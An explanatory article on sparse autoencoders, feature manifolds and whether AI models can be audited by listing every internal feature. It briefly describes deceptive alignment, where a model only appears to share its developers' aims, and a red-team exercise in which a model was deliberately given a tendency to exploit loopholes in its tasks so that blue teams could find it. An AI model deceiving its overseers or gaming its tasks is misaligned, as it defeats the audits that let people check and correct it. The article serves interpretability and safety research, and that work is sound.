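# Feature manifolds and the plan to audit AI models by listing their features

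## What feature lists, dictionaries and feature manifolds are

Enumerative safety is a proposed way to show that an AI model is safe by listing everything the model represents internally and checking the list for anything dangerous. The proposal comes from mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal workings of neural networks. Since 2023 the field's main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that breaks a model's internal states into a long list of components. Researchers at first pictured these components as directions in a high-dimensional space, with one direction per concept. Work from 2024 to 2026 suggests that models store many concepts, such as days of the week, ages and colours, as curves and surfaces. Researchers call these shapes feature manifolds and disagree about how they affect a safety check that depends on a list.

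Auditors look inside a model because good behaviour in tests proves little if the model might behave differently elsewhere. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that standard behavioural measures are not robust to deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developers' aims. These measures include red-teaming, in which testers attack a model with hostile prompts.

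### Activations and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Llama 3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, the vector that passes from layer to layer has 4,096 entries, so each activation is a point in 4,096-dimensional space. A feature is a property or variable that the model represents in these vectors and uses in its computation, such as the text being in French or the day under discussion being Tuesday.

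That definition is looser than an auditor would like. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, an Anthropic paper that much of this literature builds on, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions of a feature and did not firmly commit to any. They wrote with one of them in mind, which counts a property as a feature if a sufficiently large model would have a neuron dedicated to it. Anyone who promises to list all of a model's features faces the same uncertainty about what belongs on the list.

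The linear representation hypothesis is a claim about how features sit in activation space. It gives each feature *i* a fixed direction **w**ᵢ and a number *a*ᵢ for how strongly the feature is present, and it makes the activation a weighted sum:

**x** = *a*₁**w**₁ + *a*₂**w**₂ + *a*₃**w**₃ + …

Only this last step has to be linear. A feature such as "this sentence is sarcastic" can depend on the input in a complicated way and still contribute to the activation along a straight line. The best-known evidence for this linearity comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Another argument is that most of the arithmetic in a neural network is linear, so the next layer can read a feature off a direction with a single dot product.

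The hypothesis has passed at least one serious test. Researchers trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and it evidently kept track of the board. Yet linear probes (simple classifiers trained on activations to detect a named property) could not recover whether a square was black or white. Chris Olah of Anthropic suggested that the network might be using different features. Neel Nanda, then an independent researcher, reported in a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper that the network represented each square as "my colour" or "opponent's colour", which a linear probe could recover. This result supports the paper's remark that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

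### More features than dimensions

A space of 4,096 dimensions can contain at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, so a layer of that size could represent only 4,096 features if their directions all had to be perpendicular. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by storing them along directions that are nearly perpendicular. The slight overlap between these directions causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, others appear slightly active too.

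Five features in a plane are enough to show the mechanism. Their directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If one feature has the value 1 and the rest are 0, the vector representing them points in the active feature's direction. Its dot product with each direction is 1 for the active feature, 0.31 for each of its neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from each result and replacing negative values with zero leaves only the active feature, at 0.69, which larger weights can restore to 1. The replacement step is a ReLU, the most common nonlinear operation in neural networks.

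The same correction can fail when two features are active together. If one inactive feature lies between them, it reads 0.62 and the two active ones read 0.19 each, so the correction removes both active features and keeps the inactive one. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning that each is usually off. If each feature is active on one input in a thousand, independently of the others, any given pair is active together on about one input in a million, which is rare enough that the errors do little harm.

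Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. They generated synthetic data with 20 features of declining importance and trained a network to compress them into 5 dimensions and then reconstruct them. A linear network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. A network with a ReLU at the output did the same when the features were dense, but as the features became sparser, it represented more of them, using directions that were not all perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was "very unclear" what carries over to full-sized networks.

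The paper's mathematics also bears on how long a complete list of features might be. A bound from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, limits the number of features a toy network can hold to a multiple of its dimensions. That multiple rises steeply as features become rarer. If *p* is the fraction of inputs on which a feature is active, the limit scales as 1 / (*p* log(1/*p*)), so it rises 500-fold when *p* falls from one in a thousand to one in a million. Examples of very rare features are easy to find. The paper notes that language models know of people with only modest public presences, including several of its authors, whose names presumably make up less than one token in a million.

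### How a sparse autoencoder builds a dictionary

Under superposition, an auditor cannot find the features by reading off neurons, since one neuron takes part in many features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find the directions afterwards, from a large sample of activations. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, a paper largely from the interpretability company Goodfire, write the training objective as follows:

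minimise ‖**x** − **zD**‖² + λ*R*(**z**), with **z** = ReLU(**xW**)

Here **x** is an activation. The matrix **W** turns it into a much longer vector **z**, called the code, most of whose entries should be zero. Each row of the matrix **D** is a direction of length one, and the product **zD** is the sum of these directions, weighted by the entries of **z**. The set of directions is called the dictionary. A latent is one direction together with the entry of **z** that gives how strongly it is active.

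The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalizes using many latents at once. *R* may be the sum of the entries of **z**, in which case λ sets how much accuracy to give up for fewer active latents. Alternatively, the designer may set a hard limit, called the sparsity budget, on how many latents can be active for one activation. The ReLU keeps every entry of **z** at zero or above, so a latent can add its direction but not subtract it. A variable that varies in both directions along a line, such as from cold to hot, therefore needs two latents.

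This objective does not measure what a latent means, so after training, a person or another AI model has to examine the inputs on which the latent is active and propose a label for it. The objective also does not measure how many of the model's features the dictionary covers. A low reconstruction error shows that the dictionary accounts for most of the variation in the sampled activations, but its latents may divide up that variation quite differently from the model.

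Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the company Conjecture, reported an early test of this in another comment on *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained a one-layer SAE on artificial data built from known features, and its dictionary matched those features almost exactly. Their first results on activations from a small language model, whose true features were unknown, were inconclusive. Researchers can still check a dictionary against the true features only when they have built those features into the data themselves. Even so, *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) describes a growing body of analyses, audits and interventions that rely on SAE features.

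### The plan to enumerate

Elhage and colleagues first set out the plan in a section of their 2022 paper headed "The Strategic Picture of Superposition". They started from the premise that developers would like to be confident that a model will *never* deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone, and that no existing method could show this. They proposed that the ability to enumerate all features would be a large step towards it, since it would supply a "universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation", meaning a way to make statements about all of those units. Testing can show that a model did not deceive on ten thousand particular prompts, for example. A complete list of features might support statements about every feature, and so perhaps about inputs that no one has tested. They also hoped that enumeration would catch "unknown unknowns", dangers that no one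 had thought to test for.

A footnote to that passage explains that an auditor can't expect to show that a model is honest by finding no "deceptive behaviour" feature in the list. A model that understands the world has to represent deception, if only to follow the plot of a crime novel. The footnote therefore suggests a subtler claim, that none of the features for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits. A circuit is a group of features, together with the weights that connect them, that jointly carry out a computation. To check the subtler claim, an auditor must list the features and then trace how they connect. This claim still covers every feature for deceptive behaviour and relies on the list to include them all, so an omission damages it as much as it damages the claim that no such features exist.

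In *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note on long-term aims, Olah (2023) returned to the plan more cautiously. He pointed out that machine learning normally deals with averages over a known distribution of inputs, whereas safety is about the worst case on unfamiliar inputs. A complete set of features might offer a "hook to enumerate over" and so cover all of a model's behaviour "in some sense". He called this a "vague, highly speculative idea" and said that the wider research direction had a significant chance of failing. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) cites these two texts as places where researchers propose checking every feature for safety.

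It is unclear who coined the term "enumerative safety". It was already in use at Anthropic by the time of *Toy Models of Superposition*, whose statement of author contributions credits Nelson Elhage with recognising the potential importance of "enumerative safety" and Dario Amodei with articulating it further. Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, later introduced the idea with the words "as Neel Nanda puts it", which readers could take to mean that Nanda coined the term.

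The most public statement of this ambition came later, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive. It described a long-run goal of performing something like a "brain scan" on a state-of-the-art model, a checkup that would reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, among many other flaws. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and that he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. By those figures, Anthropic had found about 3% of the concepts at best. The essay does not show how he arrived at a billion, and the estimate assumes that concepts come in countable units, which feature manifolds call into question.

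### Complete and targeted audits

Much of the later disagreement depends on what auditors claim to have covered. In a complete audit, the auditor claims to have covered everything the model represents, so a feature's absence from the list is evidence that the model lacks it. In a targeted audit, the auditor looks for a particular problem, or for any problem they can find, without claiming full coverage. Evidence of a problem can then be judged without a complete list, but an auditor who finds no problem has learned little.

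If a dangerous feature is missing from the list, how strongly that suggests the model lacks it depends on the list's coverage. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model contains a particular dangerous feature, and the list covers a random 3% of the model's features. If the feature is not on the list, the auditor should lower that probability to about 49%. With 99% coverage, the auditor should lower it to about 1%. Even this calculation overstates what the list can show, because it assumes that dangerous features are as easy to find as harmless ones. It also assumes that someone knows the list's coverage, which requires knowing how many features the model has.

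Amodei describes an exercise in targeted auditing. A "red team" at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and several "blue teams" tried to work out what was wrong. Multiple blue teams succeeded, some of them with the help of interpretability tools. They didn't need a complete list of features, because they could stop once they found the problem. They also knew there was a problem to find, which an ordinary auditor does not. Amodei's "brain scan" falls between the two kinds of audit, because he asks for a high probability of identifying a wide range of issues, which is much weaker than a guarantee of finding all of them.

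Researchers have long made this distinction. Segerie quotes an earlier list of reasons to do interpretability research, in which Nanda calls auditing for deception "a much lower bar than fully auditing a model". By July 2025, when Robert Wiblin interviewed him, Nanda was at Google DeepMind and had stopped hoping to reverse-engineer models fully, instead seeing interpretability as one useful tool among many. Barez and colleagues now treat "pragmatic" interpretability and "ambitious" interpretability, which aims at complete mechanistic understanding, as separate research orientations.

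### Features that are not directions

Everything so far has assumed that a feature is a direction with a number attached. The days of the week make a convenient example of one that is not. In the activations of Llama 3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues found the days arranged in a cycle, in agreement with earlier work by other groups. An idealised version is easy to write down. Number the days from 0 to 6, give day *j* the angle θ = 2π*j*/7, and place it at

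**f**(θ) = *r* cos θ **v**₁ + *r* sin θ **v**₂ + **b**

where **v**₁ and **v**₂ are perpendicular directions of length one, *r* is the radius of the circle and **b** is its centre.

The intrinsic dimension of a shape is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on it. For the circle this is 1, because the angle alone identifies the day. The embedding dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the shape. For the circle this is 2, because no straight line contains it. The linear hypothesis assigns each feature a ray, for which both dimensions are 1. The same researchers found that colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around the bowl and lightness as the other coordinate, so the intrinsic dimension is 2 and the embedding dimension is 3.

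A multi-dimensional feature needs two or more coordinates in activation space and cannot be split into independent one-dimensional features. The circle is an example. It could be listed as two features, "cosine of the day" and "sine of the day", but they would not be independent, because their squares always add up to 1 and so the cosine leaves at most two possible values for the sine. Rotating the axes does not remove this dependence, because a circle looks the same after any rotation. If a model instead stored a text's formality and length along two directions, and the two varied independently, they would be two one-dimensional features and could be listed separately.

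A feature manifold is the curve or surface that a continuous feature traces in activation space as its value changes. In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks flat up close, as the surface of the Earth does. Bhalla and colleagues concede that their use of the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope", since nobody has shown that the shapes in real models meet the strict definition.

Position on a manifold works differently from strength along a direction. Doubling the value of a feature on a ray means there is more of it, but doubling the radius of the circle does not turn one day into another. The point halfway along a straight line from Monday to Thursday falls inside the circle, where there is no day. A dictionary could give each of the seven days its own direction, and one that covers a manifold piece by piece does something close to this. The list would then have seven entries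 where the model arguably has one variable, and it would not record that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday.

To accommodate such features, Bhalla and colleagues generalise the linear hypothesis to what they call an additive mixture of manifolds. Suppose that a model has manifolds *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on, of which only a small set *S* is active for any one activation. Then

**x** = Σ **f**ᵢ(*m*ᵢ), summed over the manifolds *i* in *S*

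where *m*ᵢ is a point on the manifold *M*ᵢ and the function **f**ᵢ gives that point's place in activation space. A sentence about a warm Tuesday might contribute one point from the circle of days and another from a curve of temperatures, and the activation would be their sum.

The linear hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a ray. A point on a ray is given by a number *a*ᵢ, zero or greater, and its place in activation space is *a*ᵢ**w**ᵢ for some fixed direction **w**ᵢ. Substituting this into the sum gives **x** = Σ *a*ᵢ**w**ᵢ, which is the earlier formula restricted to the active features. In the general model, superposition occurs when the embedding dimensions of all the manifolds add up to more than the dimension of the activation space, with each circle counting for two dimensions and each ray for one. The paper presents the model as a setting for proofs and does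 not claim that real networks satisfy it.

The people who proposed enumeration already knew about this possibility. *Toy Models of Superposition* has an appendix titled "What about Multidimensional Features?", though its main text treats features as directions. Curvature does not in itself make SAEs useless. As Bhalla and colleagues point out, a dictionary that reconstructs activations accurately must preserve their geometry, but the question is whether it organises that geometry in a form that anyone can interpret. For an audit, it also matters whether anyone could tell that the resulting list was complete.

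There are three positions on whether the plan to list and check every feature can work if many features are manifolds. The first is that it can't, because a curve has no natural finite list of directions and no one can ever show that a dictionary of directions is complete. The second is that manifolds improve the plan's prospects, because an auditor who lists whole curves and surfaces gets a shorter and better-organised list. Olah similarly hoped to find order among features by grouping them into families. The third is that the shape of features matters much less than either side thinks, because useful audits are targeted and have never depended on a complete list.

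## The case that continuous features defeat a complete list

The case against a complete list of directions starts from the idea that a list needs countable units, which a continuum does not supply. Much of this idea comes from Lewis Smith's essay on the strong feature hypothesis. The second argument is that a dictionary that cuts a continuous feature into directions may need a number of latents that grows exponentially with the feature's dimension. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove a version of this claim in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. The third argument extends their work to checking a continuous feature for danger, which runs into similar growth however compactly the feature is listed.

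### A continuum has no natural number of parts

Smith was on Google DeepMind's interpretability team and worked on SAEs when he wrote the essay. He separates a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent many features as directions, from a strong form, that they represent all features this way. He regards the weak form as well supported. The plan to list every feature depends on the strong form, and also assumes that each direction has a single meaning a person can understand. Finding millions of such directions is good evidence for the weak form, but it doesn't show whether the network also represents things in other ways.

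Smith's objection to training a wider dictionary to look for more features draws on a remark by Leo Gao, in a paper with OpenAI, that the limit of ever wider SAEs is uninteresting. With enough latents, an SAE could give every data point its own latent. It would then reconstruct the sample perfectly, but its list of features would be a copy of the data. An auditor therefore can't use good reconstruction to judge when a dictionary has reached the right size.

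Problems can arise long before that limit. Smith imagines a model that represents coloured shapes with six features, one for each of three colours and three shapes. An SAE with enough latents could instead learn nine, one for each combination, such as "red circle" or "blue square". This longer list is more specific but has no entry for red. It is also more likely to be incomplete. If the training sample contains no green triangles, nothing in training would lead the SAE to learn a latent for them, whereas the six-entry list already covers them. With ten attributes of ten values each, a list of the values would have 100 entries, while a list of the combinations would have ten billion.

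Smith compares this kind of catalogue to the number system of Funes, a Jorge Luis Borges character who forgets nothing and gives every number its own name. The names distinguish the numbers but don't show the relations between them that make arithmetic possible. A finer catalogue of a model could likewise be more precise without helping anyone understand how the model works.

Smith is also wary of the claim that models contain orders of magnitude more features than Anthropic's largest dictionary found. One argument for it is that models can recall facts for which nobody has found a latent. This points to missing features only if a model needs a separate direction for each fact, which Smith doubts. A chess program may rank one move above another because of a deep search through later positions, even though no part of the program represents the reason. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett,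 he calls such knowledge tacit. If a model had a dangerous disposition of this kind, a complete list of its explicit features would not contain it, whether the entries were directions or manifolds.

Smith's main examples are not continuous, and continuity makes the counting problem worse. The correct count for the coloured shapes is six, even if the SAE misses it, but a circle has no correct count, however many latents an SAE uses for it. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs of different sizes on points from a circle, including some with 4, 8 and 24 latents. The larger ones lowered the training loss slightly by tiling the circle, using many latents that were each active on only part of it. The loss kept falling until the SAEs were using dozens of latents for the circle.

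This objection applies only to features that vary continuously, such as temperature and colour, whose values an auditor could never finish listing. The days of the week take only seven values, so an auditor can list them all. Even for continuous features, an auditor could avoid the problem by counting each whole curve as one entry, which is the starting point of the second position.

### How many latents a sphere needs

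If a dictionary splits a continuous feature into directions, the number of latents it needs depends on how accurate the reconstruction must be and how many latents can be active at once. It needs the most latents when only one can be active at a time. A circle of radius 1 illustrates how the count works.

Take a point on the circle at an angle φ from a latent's direction. The SAE can choose how strongly the latent is active, and the best choice is cos φ, which leaves an error of sin φ. If *n* latents sit at equal intervals around the circle, the worst-placed points lie halfway between two neighbours, at an angle of π/*n* from each. To keep the error to 0.1 or less everywhere, the dictionary needs

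sin(π/*n*) ≤ 0.1

which gives *n* ≥ 31.4, so 32 latents.

On a sphere, each latent serves a round cap. At the same tolerance the cap extends arcsin(0.1), or about 5.7 degrees, from the latent's direction. The caps together must cover the sphere, so the number of latents is at least the sphere's area divided by the area of one cap. For the unit sphere in *d* dimensions, one cap occupies the fraction

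∫₀^β sin^(*d*−2) θ dθ ÷ ∫₀^π sin^(*d*−2) θ dθ, with β = arcsin(0.1)

For an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, this fraction is about 1/399, so the dictionary needs at least 399 latents. In six dimensions, the fraction is about 1.7 millionths, and the dictionary needs at least about 590,000 latents. The true number is higher because caps have to overlap to leave no gaps. At 590,000 latents each, about 58 six-dimensional features would fill Anthropic's largest dictionary, which has 34 million latents.

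If several latents can be active together, 12 latents can reconstruct every point in the six-dimensional space with zero error, using at most six at once. Six perpendicular directions span the space, and each needs a positive and a negative latent because a latent can only add its direction.

Much of the fall from 590,000 to 12 comes from adding a second active latent. The table applies the same comparison of areas to the six-dimensional sphere, again with a tolerance of 0.1. For simplicity, each direction counts both ways, positive and negative, which halves the figure for one active latent. All entries except the last are lower bounds.

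| Directions active at once | Directions needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | at least about 290,000 |
| 2 | at least 142 |
| 3 | at least 17 |
| 4 | at least 8 |
| 5 | at least 6 |
| 6 | 6 |

The tolerance matters almost as much as the sparsity budget. An error of 0.1 on a sphere of radius 1 means that the reconstruction accounts for 99% of the squared length of each point. Bhalla and colleagues accepted SAEs for analysis if they explained more than 85% of the variance in activations. If every point on the six-dimensional sphere had to meet only that standard, the lower bound for one active latent would fall from 590,000 to about 640. Halving the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.05 would raise the bound to about 19 million. The count keeps growing as the tolerance shrinks, so it doesn't give the continuum a natural number of parts.

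### The bound that Dalili and Mahdavi prove

Dalili and Mahdavi turn this kind of counting into a theorem that covers any sparsity budget. They consider a feature that lies in a flat subspace of dimension *d*, with *d* at least 2, and look at its possible values at a fixed distance *t* from the origin. They ask how many directions a dictionary must contain so that every such value lies within ε of the span of at most *k* of them. If *k* is smaller than *d*, the number *N* of directions satisfies

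*N* ≥ *C* (*t*/ε)^((*d*−*k*)/*k*)

where *C* is a positive constant that depends on *d*, *k* and the range of the feature's values, but not on ε. With one active latent the exponent is *d* − 1, which is where the exponential growth comes from. In six dimensions the exponent drops from 5 to 2 when a second latent may be active and to 1 with a third. Once *k* reaches *d*, *d* directions are enough and the error is zero.

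The proof compares areas, as the cap argument does. There are at most *kN*^*k* ways to choose up to *k* directions from a dictionary of *N*. For each choice, the points on the sphere within ε of its span form a thin band, whose area shrinks in proportion to (ε/*t*)^(*d*−*k*) or faster. Since the bands together must cover a region of fixed area, *N*^*k* must grow at least in proportion to (*t*/ε)^(*d*−*k*). Taking the *k*th root gives the bound.

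Dalili and Mahdavi assume that region of fixed area exists, a condition they call local richness. The feature's values must fill an entire spherical cap inside the subspace, of some angular radius ρ, and ε must be smaller than *t* sin ρ. This is a strong condition for a manifold. Dalili and Mahdavi call *d* the intrinsic dimension, but it is the dimension of the flat subspace, which for a curved feature is the embedding dimension. One of their illustrations is a helix, which they list with *d* = 3 although a helix is a curve and has intrinsic dimension 1. A thin curve that winds through six dimensions has *d* = 6 and fills no cap. The number of latents needed to tile it grows roughly in proportion to its length, so a curve on the unit sphere twice as long as the circle needs no more than 63 latents at a tolerance of 0.1. The exponential bound therefore applies to features that fill many dimensions,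 and does not follow from curvature alone.

Dalili and Mahdavi also extend the bound to activations that contain several features at once. The tolerance ε then becomes ε + η + μ*st*, where η is an upper bound on the noise, *s* is the largest number of features active together, and μ measures how much their subspaces overlap. The extra terms weaken the bound considerably. If up to 20 features can be active at once and μ is 0.01, a tolerance of 0.1*t* becomes 0.3*t* even without noise. For a six-dimensional feature and one latent, this reduces the factor multiplying *C* from 100,000 to about 410.

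They tested for this slow improvement in real activations from GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They took the parts of activations that an SAE attributed to times and dates, which needed ten dimensions to account for 90% of their variance, and approximated each part with a single latent, scaled to fit it best. As they increased the number of available latents, the largest relative error fell slowly. Under the theorem's scaling for ten dimensions, halving the error takes about 512 times as many latents. However, the experiment allowed only one latent per feature, so it cannot show that an SAE would use just one if it could use more.

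### Why training might split a feature anyway

Geometry does not require 590,000 latents if an SAE has room for 12 and can have six active at once. Dalili and Mahdavi's other result gives a reason training might still favour feature splitting, in which a dictionary spreads one feature over many latents. The result applies to SAEs whose penalty is λ times the sum of the latents' strengths.

A dictionary with one latent along each axis can exactly reconstruct a point on the unit circle at 45 degrees. Each latent needs a strength of about 0.71, for a total of 1.41, whereas a single diagonal latent would need a strength of only 1. If the loss is half the squared error plus a penalty of λ times the total strength, with λ = 0.1, the best reconstruction from the two axes has a loss of 0.131, and the best from the diagonal latent has a loss of 0.095. Adding the diagonal latent therefore lowers the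 loss, even though the two axes already span the plane.

The same reduction in loss is possible in higher dimensions. The penalty makes an SAE reconstruct each active coordinate too weakly by λ, so with *d* active axes the error has length λ√*d*. A single latent pointing in the right direction would leave an error of only λ. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any direction other than an axis strictly lowers the average loss, and that a continuous path leads from the compact basis to a dictionary with a lower loss. They argue that adding latents keeps lowering the loss until every direction lies within an angle of about λ/*t* of some latent, which takes on the order of (*t*/λ)^(*d*−1) latents.

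In places, the paper presents this as inevitable for any trained dictionary, but its conclusion is more careful. The analysis assumes that the SAE finds the best possible strengths for each activation, and Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that it does not show that SAEs with a hard limit on active latents must fragment. Those SAEs do not penalise the sum of the strengths. Training still favours using few latents for each feature, but for a different reason, which is that all the features in an activation share the same limit.

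Experiments by Michaud and colleagues bear on the assumption about best strengths. On higher-dimensional hollow spheres, where all points have the same length, the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. When the points varied in length between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at roughly 2*d* latents in *d* dimensions (about 12 when *d* is six), which is the number of positive and negative directions in a basis. Michaud and colleagues consider varying lengths more realistic because features in real models differ in intensity.

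The encoder may explain the difference. In the SAEs tested, a latent becomes active when the dot product of the activation with a fixed vector passes a threshold. On a circle of fixed radius, a high threshold picks out a narrow arc. But a latent that must also respond at radius 0.5 needs a threshold so low that, at radius 2, it responds to everything within about 75 degrees of the vector's direction. Narrow tiles are then impossible, even though they would still be better if the latents' strengths could be set optimally.

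Dalili and Mahdavi report a test in which the number of latents a feature took up depended on the sparsity budget, a hard limit on how many latents can be active at once. They trained SAEs on artificial activations, each the sum of four features drawn from a set of 256. With a budget of 64, a 4-dimensional feature took up about 8 latents and a 16-dimensional one about 32, again close to 2*d*. When they cut the budget to 32, the 4-dimensional features still took up about 8, but the 16-dimensional ones took up about 647 on average. Even then, the SAE explained only 47% of the variance within the 16-dimensional features, down from 93%.

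So the explosion occurs mainly when the budget is too small for the features. Bhalla and colleagues prove that a fixed group of latents no larger than the manifold's embedding dimension can be enough. The dictionary must contain a group that spans the manifold's subspace, its directions must overlap little, and its reconstruction must be accurate. This is subspace capture, though the SAEs they trained on Llama 3.1-8B did not achieve it so compactly. The counting argument therefore shows only that a list of directions can become enormously long.

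### Checking a continuum

Even with a compact list of features, the auditor would still have to check the values they can take. Twelve latents can describe every point on a six-dimensional sphere, but an auditor who knows their directions still doesn't know which points lead to harmful behaviour. The auditor has to try different values or find an argument that covers them all.

An auditor might test a model by steering it, which means changing its activations during a run and watching the output. On a circle, 32 evenly spaced test points leave every value within 0.1 radians of a tested one. A surface with two such circular coordinates needs 32², or 1,024 points, and a manifold with six needs 32⁶, or about a billion. The exponent is the manifold's intrinsic dimension, because the test points only have to follow the manifold. A longer curve needs more points, but the number of dimensions it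 winds through doesn't affect the count.

Features also act together. An auditor who tests 1,000 circular features one at a time, at 32 values each, needs 32,000 tests. Testing every pair, with all combinations of values, takes about 511 million, and testing every triple takes more than five trillion. Some of this growth would occur without continuity, since 1,000 on-or-off features already form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Continuity multiplies the number of tests by 1,024 for each pair and by about 33,000 for each triple.

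Even these numbers depend on nothing dangerous happening between the test points. To rule that out, an auditor needs a limit on how fast the model's behaviour can change as the feature's value changes. Suppose some measure of harm changes by at most 2 for each unit of distance. Every point on the circle lies within 0.1 of a test point, so a reading below 0.3 at all 32 would guarantee a value below 0.5 everywhere. Without such a limit, no finite number of tests gives a guarantee. Somewhat encouragingly, Bhalla and colleagues found that the model's output probabilities changed smoothly as they steered from one value of a concept to the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday. But smooth changes in the cases they tried don't establish a limit that holds for every context.

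With a continuous feature, the auditor may also have to check where the model's behaviour changes, instead of marking the whole feature safe or dangerous. Suppose a model represents a user's age along a curve, and its developer wants it to withhold certain material from anyone under 18. The auditor has to establish that the behaviour changes at the right place on the curve. On a curve, isolated points separate acceptable values from unacceptable ones. On a surface the boundary is a line, and in six dimensions it is a five-dimensional surface. The auditor has to specify this boundary before checking the model against it. The right boundary may also depend on other features, such as the country whose law applies.

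A list of ordinary directions also has part of this problem, because each latent has a strength and someone must decide how much is too much. One threshold may be enough for a feature on a ray, but an unacceptable range of values on a circle has two ends, and there may be several such ranges.

### Why the numbers may stay small

The best reply to the argument about checking is that the manifolds researchers have reported are low-dimensional. The days, years, ages and temperatures that Bhalla and colleagues studied vary along one coordinate, and their colours vary along two. On this view, the exponential growth in the number of tests is harmless because the exponent is the number of coordinates, which is only 1 or 2. If a model had 1,000 circular features and 1,000 surfaces of the kind described above, testing each one separately would take about a million steering runs, a large but ordinary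 job for an automated system. Boundaries would also be manageable, because a few numbers can mark a range of ages or temperatures.

The reply depends on how researchers found these examples. Bhalla and colleagues chose concepts that they expected to vary continuously and wrote sentence templates in which little else changed. This method is sensible for revealing a curve but unlikely to find a feature with eight interacting coordinates. When they searched without preselected concepts, they also found a manifold for uncertainty in scientific measurements, which suggests that more manifolds, of unknown size, remain to be found.

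Whole activations have more dimensions. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates intrinsic dimension, layer by layer, for six language models whose activations have between 768 and 2,048 entries. In every model the estimate peaked at about 19 to 22, which is far below the number of entries but also far above 1 or 2. But an activation is a sum of many features, and twenty curves or ten surfaces active together would give about the same estimate as one feature with twenty coordinates, so this result does not refute the reply.

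The number of tests an auditor needs depends on whether the features can be judged separately. If the activation combines twenty circular features and each can be judged separately with 32 tests, the auditor needs 640 tests. If whether one feature's value is safe depends on the values of the other nineteen, the same resolution requires 32²⁰ tests, a number with 31 digits.

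## The case that geometric units make an audit more complete

People who hold the second position think lists of directions run into trouble because directions are the wrong thing to list, and they would list whole curves and surfaces instead. Olah sketched a version of this idea in 2023, and researchers at Goodfire have since built a research programme around it. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, published in May 2026, argues that people who fully understood a model's representations and computations could "audit them with confidence", and that understanding geometry is a necessary step. Goodfire's researchers also ran most of the experiments that support this view, so independent replication would be especially valuable.

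### Feature families

Olah noticed that features often form families, whose members do the same job for different values of some variable, such as orientation, scale or hue. His clearest examples come from vision models, because superposition makes such structure harder to find in language models. In language models, he pointed to neurons that each respond to a particular token in a particular language. With 1,000 words and 20 languages, that family would have 20,000 members, but an auditor who saw the pattern could write one entry with two variables. Olah compared this to a large database, which people can understand because it has a structure.

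He reasoned that activation space is far too big to examine point by point, so researchers break it into features. If there are then too many features to examine, they might break those into families in the same way. In the vision models, the circuits that connected the features varied in step with the same variables. This could help an auditor show that no feature for deception takes part in certain circuits, since checking one pattern of connections might cover a whole family.

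A feature manifold is a family whose variable is continuous. Goodfire gives an example from a language model, a shape that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore". "Door" is at one end, "car" is further along and "wire" is at the other end. Goodfire lists 23 SAE latents that reconstruct this shape. None of their automated labels mentions rhyme, and the labels include words beginning with "Hor", the word "correlation", the names of parties in legal opinions and the sides of triangles.

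Grouping latents into manifolds might shorten the list an audit has to cover. Suppose a dictionary has 32,768 latents, like the smaller ones that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama 3.1-8B, and that these latents divide into separate groups of 23, each forming one manifold with a single coordinate.

| Work for the auditor | Separate latents | Manifolds |
|---|---|---|
| Entries to understand | 32,768 | about 1,425 |
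| Pairs of entries | about 537 million | about 1 million |
| Steering tests to cover every pair | about 537 million, with one strength per latent | about 1.04 billion, with 32 values per manifold |

Grouping leaves the auditor with 23 times fewer entries to understand and about 529 times fewer pairs to consider. But the number of steering tests nearly doubles, because each manifold needs testing at many values. Testing each latent at two strengths would quadruple the number of tests for latents, and grouping would then require fewer. Grouping therefore makes the list easier to understand but may not reduce the number of tests.

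Listing manifolds would probably shorten an auditor's list less in practice than the rhyme example suggests. Goodfire chose that example to make a point, and other manifolds may account for fewer latents. The latent labelled as legal parties presumably responds to legal parties as well as helping to represent rhyme, so an auditor who has listed the rhyme manifold still can't cross that latent off.

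A list of families could also be more complete, because an entry with a coordinate covers values that nobody sampled. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *The Shape of Beliefs*. They gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, long series of random numbers from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number had roughly the right mean and spread. They then trained linear probes to recognise the activations for different means, spaced 50 apart between 300 and 700. They could construct the probe for a mean of 350 from those for 300 and 400, without training it. The interpolation has limits, since a probe trained to distinguish two neighbouring means became less accurate on means further away.

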